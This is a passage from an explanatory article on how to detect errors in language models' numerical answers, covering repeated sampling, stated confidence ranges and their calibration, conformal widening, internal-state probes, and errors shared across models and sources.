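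Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get a more useful second guess without the wait. They asked students to date 40 historical events. Half later simply guessed again. The others had to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new guess. The table shows how much averaging improved on the first guess, and how often the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date.

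| Second guess | Gain in accuracy | Opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| Same person, from a new premise | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

The last column explains the gains. If the truth is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is no better than picking one at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average 95, which is closer than either guess. Even when people started from a new premise, their two guesses mostly erred in the same direction, much as the models' did.

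The benefit of the new premise is disputed. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and concluded that the special instructions were unnecessary. Students who guessed again without them often repeated their first answer, and the difference between the groups disappeared under accuracy measures that didn't depend on the number of repeats.

A later experiment used a method closer to Fermi's. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, had 285 people estimate facts about animals, such as a zebra's lifespan, twice. To make their second guess, some first estimated the same property for two similar animals. Averaging their two guesses reduced the error by 2.6% to 3.9%, a larger reduction than with the new-premise instructions. But when the researchers left out the fifth of participants who gained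 most and the fifth who gained least, as Herzog and Hertwig had done, the new-premise instructions reduced the error more.

People who couldn't see their first guess were more likely than those who could to make a second guess on the other side of the truth, whatever method they used. This result supports withholding a model's first answer when asking it again.

Practice can remove the benefit of averaging one's own repeated estimates. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After training with feedback, participants became much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own answers no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. The models on realFP also gave similar answers each time, but those answers were not accurate.

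### Whether a wide spread warns of an error

The spread of a model's answers can warn users of errors only if the answers vary more on questions the model gets wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič didn't directly test whether they do. Chuang and colleagues found no clear link between the spread and how much the median improved on the most common answer, but this doesn't show whether the spread predicts errors.

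The realFP data show that a model's answers can agree closely and still be wrong. For five of the 15 models, at least three answers in a team of five were identical on at least half of the questions. One of these models, Qwen3 4B, was right to the order of magnitude in only 16.8% of its answers. When such a majority is right, at least three of the five answers are right, so this can have happened on at most 28% of questions (16.8 ÷ 0.6). The model therefore agreed on a wrong number in at least 44% of the cases where a majority agreed (22 of every 50). If all five answers usually matched, the figure is at least about two-thirds.

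The spread also depends on the temperature setting. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models, the typical spread more than quadrupled, while the error of the combined answer changed by less than 1%, so a cut-off chosen at one temperature may be useless at another.

Comparing different models looks more promising, even though averaging their answers helps little, because a large enough gap between two answers signals an error even if both are wrong. If the errors in two answers have the same standard deviation and a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the gap between the answers is √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of a single error. This factor is 0.43 for two answers from one model (*r* = 0.906) and 0.91 for answers from two different models (*r* = 0.59), so the typical gap is about twice as wide between models.

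To find mistakes in the answer key, Fortuna and Bertalanič listed the questions on which the 15 models' estimates largely agreed but missed the reference answer by at least 1.5 powers of ten. They counted estimates as agreeing if the middle half fell within a factor of ten. Only 29 of the 529 questions qualified. The researchers could check four of them independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. The models' average error was above 1.3 powers of ten on half of all questions, so their estimates were often far off without agreeing this closely. Comparing many models' answers would probably have flagged a large share of those misses.

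The data don't show how many false alarms such a comparison would raise. This matters less than usual on realFP because each model got between 66% and 88% of its answers wrong by the order-of-magnitude standard, so even random flags would mostly land on wrong answers. A user could also ask the model for a range instead of a single number, as Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did in *LLMs are Overconfident*.

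These figures may not apply to reasoning models. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched thinking off, limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and excluded a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, because it reached that limit on most attempts. They say that longer reasoning and looking up reference values for the factors in each question have still to be tested. Unlike averaging, both could change the question-level error. The leading models of late 2026 can do both, so their errors on such questions may be much smaller and less alike.

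## Stated ranges and whether they can be trusted

A fixed tolerance for how far two answers may differ treats rough guesses and precise figures alike. A user can instead ask the model for a range with each answer, such as one with a 90% chance of containing the true value, and use the ranges to decide whether the answers conflict. This works only if the model's 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time.

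### A margin of error for each answer

Suppose a model recalls that a country has 8 million cars, and a derivation gives 20 million. On a logarithmic scale the gap is log₁₀(20 ÷ 8), or about 0.40. Each answer has a 90% range that extends a factor of two either way, which is 4 to 16 million for the recalled figure and 10 to 40 million for the derived one.

1. Take the distance from each answer to the end of its range, which is log₁₀ 2, or 0.301.
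2. Divide it by 1.645, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. This gives each answer a standard error of 0.183.
3. Combine the two standard errors: √(0.183² + 0.183²) ≈ 0.259.
4. Divide the gap by the result: 0.398 ÷ 0.259 ≈ 1.5.

Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors only about 5% of the time, so two is a common cut-off, and this pair is not flagged. If the model had given ranges half as wide on the logarithmic scale (a factor of 1.41 either way), the same gap would be about 3.1 standard errors and the pair would be flagged. The same two answers can therefore pass or fail the check depending only on the width of the model's stated ranges.

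Checking whether the ranges overlap is quicker but less sensitive. Two equally wide 90% ranges stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates reaches 2.3 times its standard error, so ranges that overlap slightly can still conflict.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero on the logarithmic scale. Shared errors violate the independence assumption. If both answers are ten times too high, the gap is still 0.40, so the test cannot detect the mistake. When errors are correlated, the formula in step 3 also overestimates the typical gap, so the test misses some real disagreements. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' estimates. At that correlation, the typical gap is only 0.91 times one answer's standard error, so the gap in the first example is 2.4 standard errors rather than 1.5 and should be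 flagged.

### Scoring a range

*Interval coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the ranges a model states. A set of 90% ranges should have a coverage of about 90%. Coverage alone is a poor target, because a range from one to a trillion would contain the population of every city on Earth. Researchers therefore also use the *interval score*, which penalises both width and misses:

score = (*U* − *L*) + (2 ÷ *α*) × miss

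*L* and *U* are the ends of the range, and *α* is the intended chance of a miss, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. The miss is the distance from the true value to the nearer end, or zero if the value is inside the range. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true value is 10⁶ and the researcher measures everything in powers of ten. A 90% range from 10⁴ to 10⁷ scores 3. A range from 10³ to 10⁵ is narrower but misses by one power of ten, so it scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. If it were stated as a 99% range, it would score 2 + 200 × 1 = 202.

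Honest ranges get the best score on average. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 2 ÷ *α* times that amount whenever the true value lies above the range. This improves the average score as long as the chance of the true value lying above the range is more than *α* ÷ 2. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

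### Ranges for estimates and statistics

Epstein and colleagues tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, on 500 Fermi questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models had to answer with ranges whose ends were whole powers of ten. On average, their 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

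Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the true value 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest this may be because each answer draws on only a random slice of the plausible values. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a range that covers 99% of the slice would contain the true value about 64% of the time, and one that covers 90% of the slice would contain it about 59% of the time. That roughly fits the flat results, but other explanations might too.

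One method based on the theory is to ask for the range many times, then take a low value from the lower ends and a high value from the upper ends. The researchers proved that this would work if their theory holds, but they didn't test the method. It would fail if all the replies clustered around the same wrong value, as the models' answers often did on realFP.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about real statistics of the sort people might look up, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning effort widened the ranges but didn't significantly increase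 how often they contained the true value.

The wording of the questions may explain part of this very low coverage. At least some of them asked for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey result usually means the sampling error. In a survey of 1,000 people, that is about three percentage points either way, far less than a model's uncertainty about a figure it can't reproduce exactly. A model that gave the sampling error would have interpreted the question reasonably, but its range would still have missed the true figure. Asking for a range with a 95% chance of containing the true figure would avoid the ambiguity.

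In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had models describe their uncertainty as a full probability distribution. The 178 questions covered health, company funding and the job market, and most combined conditions in ways unlikely to appear in any published source. One question was about the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

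The researchers compared each model's estimate with one based on a few randomly chosen people, companies or job advertisements from the group in question. Overall, the models' estimates were as accurate as those based on about five such examples. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-example estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the funding questions and 37% of the job-market questions.

The models' stated uncertainty was too small for company funding and health, and too large for the job market. A correction that improves the ranges on one subject could therefore make them worse on another. Larger uncertainty was a reliable sign of larger error on the health questions, but not on the other two subjects. Changing the temperature, the instructions or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

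A user can also fix the range and ask the model how likely the range is to contain the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for ranges extending 20 years either way, models gave an average confidence of 80.5% and were right 92.0% of the time. Across ranges of different widths, their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task. Asking this way can therefore produce underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

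### Ranges for forecasts

Models have done better at forecasting. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions generated from news articles, such as how large the silver shortage would be in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's did so least often, at 61.5%.

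Coverage fell as the quantities grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For answers over 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges, but they still missed 32% of the outcomes.

Coverage improved when the prompt stated a confidence level. GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68.2% with no stated level to 75.3% when the prompt specified 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 67.0% to 73.6%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6% but barely changed GPT-5.1's.

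Every model tended to give wider ranges on questions where its estimate was further off, so a user could treat an unusually wide range as a warning, even if the model's ranges are too narrow overall.

Forecasting differs from recall because part of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet. Even someone who knew everything about today's silver market would need a range for next year's shortage. Last year's shortage is fixed, so a range for it only has to allow for errors in the model's memory, the sources and the reading of the question. A model could judge one kind of uncertainty well and the other badly, so coverage on forecasts is weak evidence about ranges for recalled figures.

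In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. For each forecast, they checked how well the model remembered the outcomes of the ten most similar past questions. Forecasts were worse when the model misremembered more of those outcomes, and the link was about three times weaker for outcomes it couldn't recall at all. They didn't ask the models for ranges or show that the false memories caused the bad forecasts. But the study suggests that asking a model a few similar questions with known answers can reveal where it is likely to go wrong.

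Newer models have the same problem in simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a report on a strategy game in progress and asked for ranges on quantities such as the number of cities a player would later have. They then replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point to see how the outcomes varied. The models' 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of those outcomes. The models ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so they might do better with more reasoning.

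Many of the ranges were too low as well as too narrow. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but they exceeded it 55.8% of the time in game forecasts 150 turns ahead and 82.3% of the time in forecasts of historical US measles figures 20 weeks ahead. On the game questions, a simple rule that added the typical growth from other games beat every model by a wide margin. The models hadn't seen those other games, so the comparison favours the rule, but it shows how much of the error came from underestimating growth.

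A model's stated ranges can still miss the true value too often when it analyses data. In *CausalDS* (2026), AI agents working as data scientists had to estimate the size of an effect and give a 95% range. For every model on both exams, the ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time, although one exam had only seven suitable tasks per run.

### What narrow ranges do to the comparison

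The table uses these results to estimate how the margin-of-error test would perform with the ranges that models actually state. It assumes that both answers scatter normally and independently around the true value, and that the test raises a flag at two stated standard errors. The last column shows how often ordinary scatter alone would raise a flag.

| Stated ranges | Actual coverage | Real errors compared with stated | Flags from ordinary scatter |
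|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate 90% ranges | 90% | the same | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90%, forecasts | 79% | 1.3 times as large | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 90%, Fermi questions | 63% | 1.8 times as large | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 95%, statistics | 43% | 3.5 times as large | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 95%, statistics | 9.5% | 16 times as large | 90% |

If the narrower ranges in the car example had coverage as low as GPT-4o-mini's, they would no longer justify a flag, because the gap of 3.1 stated standard errors would be only about 1.7 actual standard errors. With Claude Haiku 4.5's ranges, the test would flag almost every comparison.

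The figures are rough, because real errors are often lopsided and shared between routes, but overconfident ranges clearly make flags less meaningful. If a gap is small relative to ranges that are too narrow, it would be even smaller relative to ranges of the proper width.

### Widening ranges by past misses

*Conformal adjustment* corrects ranges by using a model's record on questions with known answers. In the version that Epstein and colleagues used, the steps are:

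1. Collect the model's ranges for *n* questions with known answers.
2. For each one, record how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take number *k*, which is (1 − *α*) × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance.

Suppose a user has 19 such questions and wants 90% ranges, so *k* is 18. The model's ranges contain the true value on 12 questions and miss it on the other seven, by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0 powers of ten. The 18th smallest distance is 1.1, so a new range of 100,000 to 1 million becomes about 8,000 to 12.6 million. The corrected range better reflects the model's past errors, but it may be too wide to be useful.

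The adjusted range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value if the new question comes from the same pool as the old ones. This doesn't require normally distributed errors or a well-calibrated model. But the guarantee is an average over the pool, so the ranges can be too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones. It also doesn't carry over to a new subject. This matters because, in tests by Renda and colleagues, models were overconfident about company funding and underconfident about the job market.

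On the Fermi questions, the adjustment brought coverage close to the target for all three models. The average interval score fell by about 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. The improvement was larger for the 99% ranges because the score penalizes their misses ten times as heavily.

Hobor and colleagues multiplied the width of each range instead of adding a fixed distance, which preserves the difference between confident and uncertain answers. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The multiplier was typically between 2 and 5, and they describe the new ranges as two to five times as wide. But their formula multiplies the full width of the original range and extends the new range by that amount on each side of the estimate, so the new ranges are four to ten times as wide. With a multiplier of 2, an estimate of 25% with a range of 20% to 30% would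 get a new range of 5% to 45%.

They recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. That is too few for a guaranteed 95% range, because step 3 would require the 16th distance and there are only 15. The minimum is 9 known answers for a 90% range, 19 for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range.

Widening the ranges is also inefficient if most of the misses are on one side. On the health questions that Hobor and colleagues used, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Raising the estimates would correct some of that error without making the ranges wider. Widening a range in the wrong place may not help at all. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), a test of forecasts about experiments, giving the model more background made its 80% ranges about 21% wider, but coverage stayed at around half.

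Epstein and colleagues also tried a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers instead of the range it writes. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the coverage of 90% ranges from 63% to 85% and that of 99% ranges from 64% to 90%. Its interval scores were worse than those of the original ranges at the 90% level and better at the higher levels. Conformal adjustment scored better at every level. They couldn't apply the method to the other two models because the developers didn't disclose enough of the probabilities.

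### Reading a range from inside the model

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, looked for a model's uncertainty in its internal activity. In their main experiments, they asked Llama-2-7B, an older open model, to continue series of numbers. They sampled 100 continuations of each series, then trained a small separate network, called a *probe*, to predict the spread of the sampled numbers. The probe's only input was the model's internal state before it wrote the first digit.

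On the same kinds of artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the numbers the model then produced. Coverage fell to 82% on real data from collections the probe hadn't seen in training, and to 68% on real data when the probe had trained only on artificial series.

Those percentages describe the model's own answers, not the true values. The method could replace repeated sampling with less computation, since a related probe predicted the next number about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples. But like self-consistency, it can't catch an error that every sample shares. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't usually have.

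## Errors that every route repeats

Magnesium has a density of 1.74 grams per cubic centimetre, and aluminium 2.70. Suppose a model has confused the two metals and learned 2.70 for magnesium. A user asks how much a solid magnesium cube with 10-centimetre sides weighs.

| Route | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | None | 2.7 kg |
| Derivation | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cm³, and 1,000 × 2.7 = 2,700 g | 2.7 kg |
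| Program | The model sets the density to 2.7 in the code, and the interpreter multiplies | 2.7 kg |
| Other units | 61.0 cubic inches × 0.0975 pounds = 5.95 pounds | 2.7 kg |
| Lookup | A handbook gives 1.74, and 1,000 × 1.74 = 1,740 g | 1.74 kg |

The four answers that rely on the model's memory match exactly, and all are 55% too high. Comparing them would not reveal the error at any tolerance, and neither would rechecking the arithmetic, which is correct. Here, only the handbook figure reveals it. The model may also know that magnesium is about a third lighter than aluminium, which might reveal the error too, but the user would have to suspect the density before thinking to ask.

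A lookup doesn't help if the model misreads the question on every route. Suppose the cube is a hollow box with walls one centimetre thick, but the model treats it as solid every time. The handbook density is correct, but the answer of 1.74 kg is about twice the true weight of 0.85 kg. Weighing the box would reveal the mistake, and asking the model to list its assumptions might too.

### Errors that survive rewording

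In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers by whether any rewording of the question would correct them. They put factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then repeated them in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. The table shows what happened to the wrong answers after ten paraphrases.

| Instructions | Right in some version | Never right, but sometimes unsure | Never right and never unsure |
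|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| One version also invites "I don't know" | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The 36% is an upper limit on the errors missed by comparing all these versions, because wrong answers can differ from each other. A user who tries only one rewording would catch fewer errors. Among the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one version, the typical share of paraphrases answered correctly was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. One rewording would therefore usually produce another wrong answer, and the user would catch the error only if the two answers differed.

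Inviting the model to say it doesn't know takes almost no effort, and it exposed most of the persistent errors. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the 4% that remained, compared with 36% of the errors that at least one rewording corrected.

### When fifteen more samples agree

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the original answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called the answer a *self-consistent error*. The table gives their counts for TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions.

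| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
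| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The largest models made about half as many errors as the smallest, but more self-consistent ones. Repeated sampling would therefore miss a larger share of errors as models grow. If larger models' answers vary less in general, an error that a small model makes in 10 of 15 samples may appear in all 15 from a large one. So the increase in self-consistent errors doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have learned more falsehoods.

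Some of these errors probably come from the training text. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on many blogs and in informal articles. Other errors involve concepts that are easy to confuse. When the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, the Moon is full, but a model repeatedly answered that it was new. These are individual cases, and confirming the causes would require access to the training data.

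A more direct test of the training data's role was uninformative. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares two models that learned from the same text but process it differently. On 182 of 200 questions about obscure facts, both models made factual errors. But each model answered only three correctly, so a large overlap was almost inevitable.

### How well detectors find these errors

Researchers usually grade error detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers,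 but the share of errors caught and the number of false alarms also depend on the user's cut-off.

Tan and colleagues tested several kinds of detector on self-consistent errors and on other errors. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to its own words | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.68 | 0.80 |
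| Spread of meanings across repeated samples | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe reading the model's internal state | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The same probe, plus one reading a second model | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Measuring the spread across samples worked very well on other errors but was close to guessing on self-consistent ones, which by definition have no spread because the samples all mean the same thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, this method scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. A score below 0.5 means it tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones.

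For the last row of the table, Tan and colleagues gave the question and Llama's answer to a second model, Qwen2.5 14B. They trained a probe on the second model's internal state and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The check took little compute because the second model didn't have to write its own answer.

They tried a second model because different models seldom share self-consistent errors. Five other models each repeated 5% to 14% of Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA, and 13% to 29% on a set of science questions. A single answer from another model would match the error more often than these figures suggest, because they count only cases where the other model gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

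The size of the second model mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the original probe scored 0.87. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from either family raised the score by less than 0.02, while adding a model with 70 billion parameters or more raised it to between 0.94 and 0.95. Much of the larger gain may come from the bigger models answering more questions correctly.

### Whether internal states make models more independent

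Gorbett and colleagues separated accuracy from independence in their study of 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For each claim, they compared two models' yes-or-no verdicts with those of probes that read the same models' internal states. They adjusted the cut-offs so that the models and probes called claims true equally often.

| Share of false claims that both accept | Models' own verdicts | Probes |
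|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance from the error rates | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by the correlation between errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' lower error rates. Their errors were no less correlated than the models' own (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison also favours the probes, because they had trained on claims with known answers and the models had not. As reported earlier, pairing models from different families barely helped.

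Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on, but a version trained on other collections scored 0.64 to 0.66, depending on the type of probe. In one collection of simple factual statements, the 10% of agreed claims that the detector ranked as most suspicious contained 78% of the shared errors. When the detector had trained only on other collections, the top 10% contained 38%. For some pairs of models, the detector did worse than guessing, with an AUROC as low as 0.11.

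Reading two models together worked no better than reading the better one alone. An ordinary probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did best, at 0.90, without specific training on shared errors. For finding shared errors, a more accurate checker looks more useful than a specialised one.

Internal states reveal so little about some errors partly because recalling a falsehood can look like recalling a fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The name and the city often appear together in text, and the same association could produce the right answer to a different question, such as where Obama taught law.

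To identify such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average right answer, they classed the error as driven by an association with the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the best probe distinguished these errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. The probability the model gave to its answer was no better than chance at distinguishing these errors, with an AUROC of 0.49.

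These errors also made up a larger share of all errors on well-known subjects, about 29% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and about 1% for those with the fewest. A subject's fame may therefore be a poor reason to trust a model's figure, though the examples involve names and places, and quantities may behave differently.

Internal states may also duplicate information that a user can get from the answers. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added a model's internal states to the combined warning signs from its output. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

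### Noticing a wrong number

Another possible check is to ask a model to inspect a number, but a model that can calculate a result may not recognise a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge whether short solutions to addition problems were valid.

To count as correct, each of the four models had to reject a faulty solution and accept a sound version of it. When the mistake appeared once, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 99% for a version of that model specialised in mathematics. When the conclusion repeated the mistake, giving Jane 16 apples, all four models had great difficulty, even though they could complete the sum correctly every time. Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell to 12%.

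The models' internal activity suggests why. Components in the middle layers compared the digits of the two stated results and responded when they matched. The correct sum became readable only in later layers, after this comparison. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activity from a late layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B into an early one, the model's accuracy on the repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points, so the right answer was available inside the model but the check didn't use it.

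A probe can sometimes read such an answer directly. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and examined its internal state at the equals sign. They balanced the set so that half of the model's answers were wrong. Probes identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, and most of the error detectors built from them were also more than 90% accurate. On word problems that required only addition, the detectors were between 80% and 90% accurate.

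The model corrected few of the errors that were found. In the word problems, a detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When Sun, Stolfo and Sachan asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected at most 21 of the wrong ones (11.8%). The best prompts left all 22 right steps unchanged. For a simple sum, a calculator would be easier and more reliable.

These methods also depend on the model having enough information to work out the right answer. A model can recompute 5 + 8, but if it has only learned the wrong density for magnesium, 2.7, a probe can't find the correct one in its internal state.

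Noticing a wrong number in ordinary text requires knowledge as well as arithmetic. *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks* (Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2025) tested this with BeNEDect, a set of 10,000 passages from sources such as news headlines, scientific papers and Wikipedia. In half of them, the researchers changed one number by adding to it, multiplying it or replacing it with a number from another passage. Models and people judged whether a specified number was wrong.

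| | Overall accuracy | Wrong numbers caught | Right numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8% | 74% | 26% |
| People | 78.3% | 64% | 7% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published results. GPT-4 Turbo caught more wrong numbers than people did, but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. Its score is the best from eight prompts. The model dates from early 2024, so newer models may do considerably better.

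Both people and GPT-4 were good at spotting large changes and impossible values, such as a negative height. They were much worse at spotting changes that left a plausible number. Annotators judged about 30% of the altered numbers impossible to detect from the passage. The wrong density in the magnesium example is also plausible, because 2.7 is normal for a light metal.

### When the sources share the error

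If the correct value is missing from the model's memory, it has to come from outside. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which both classify errors by cause, recommend external evidence for wrong knowledge because a model can be both confident and consistent about it. Kim, Gal and colleagues' results support this advice. When the model was never right and never unsure, only methods that added outside knowledge corrected errors at a rate clearly above zero, and they corrected only about 20%. Kim, Gal and colleagues suggest that the added material has to contain the specific fact the model lacks.

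The source can also repeat the model's error. If a model wrongly learned from blogs that aluminium is the lightest structural metal, a web search may return those same blogs, and the result would match the model's answer because both have the same origin. Ten pages that copied a figure from one report are no more reliable than that report. Anyone who quoted the water figures in the Chilean government document described earlier, for example, would also have repeated its confusion of litres with cubic metres.

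A user can check whether two sources are independent by tracing each figure back to the measurement or count behind it. Two publishers that take a country's population from the same census share any error in that census, while a separate survey or a register of residents could expose it. If two sources contain the same unusual mistake or the same string of unrounded digits, that suggests copying.

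Checking the definition and unit at the original source also helps, since copies often leave them out. If the original is unavailable, a comparison with a familiar amount can expose a very large error, as when Masley divided a town's supposed water use by its population. A comparison that rough would not expose a density for magnesium 55% too high, but weighing a piece of the metal and measuring its volume would.
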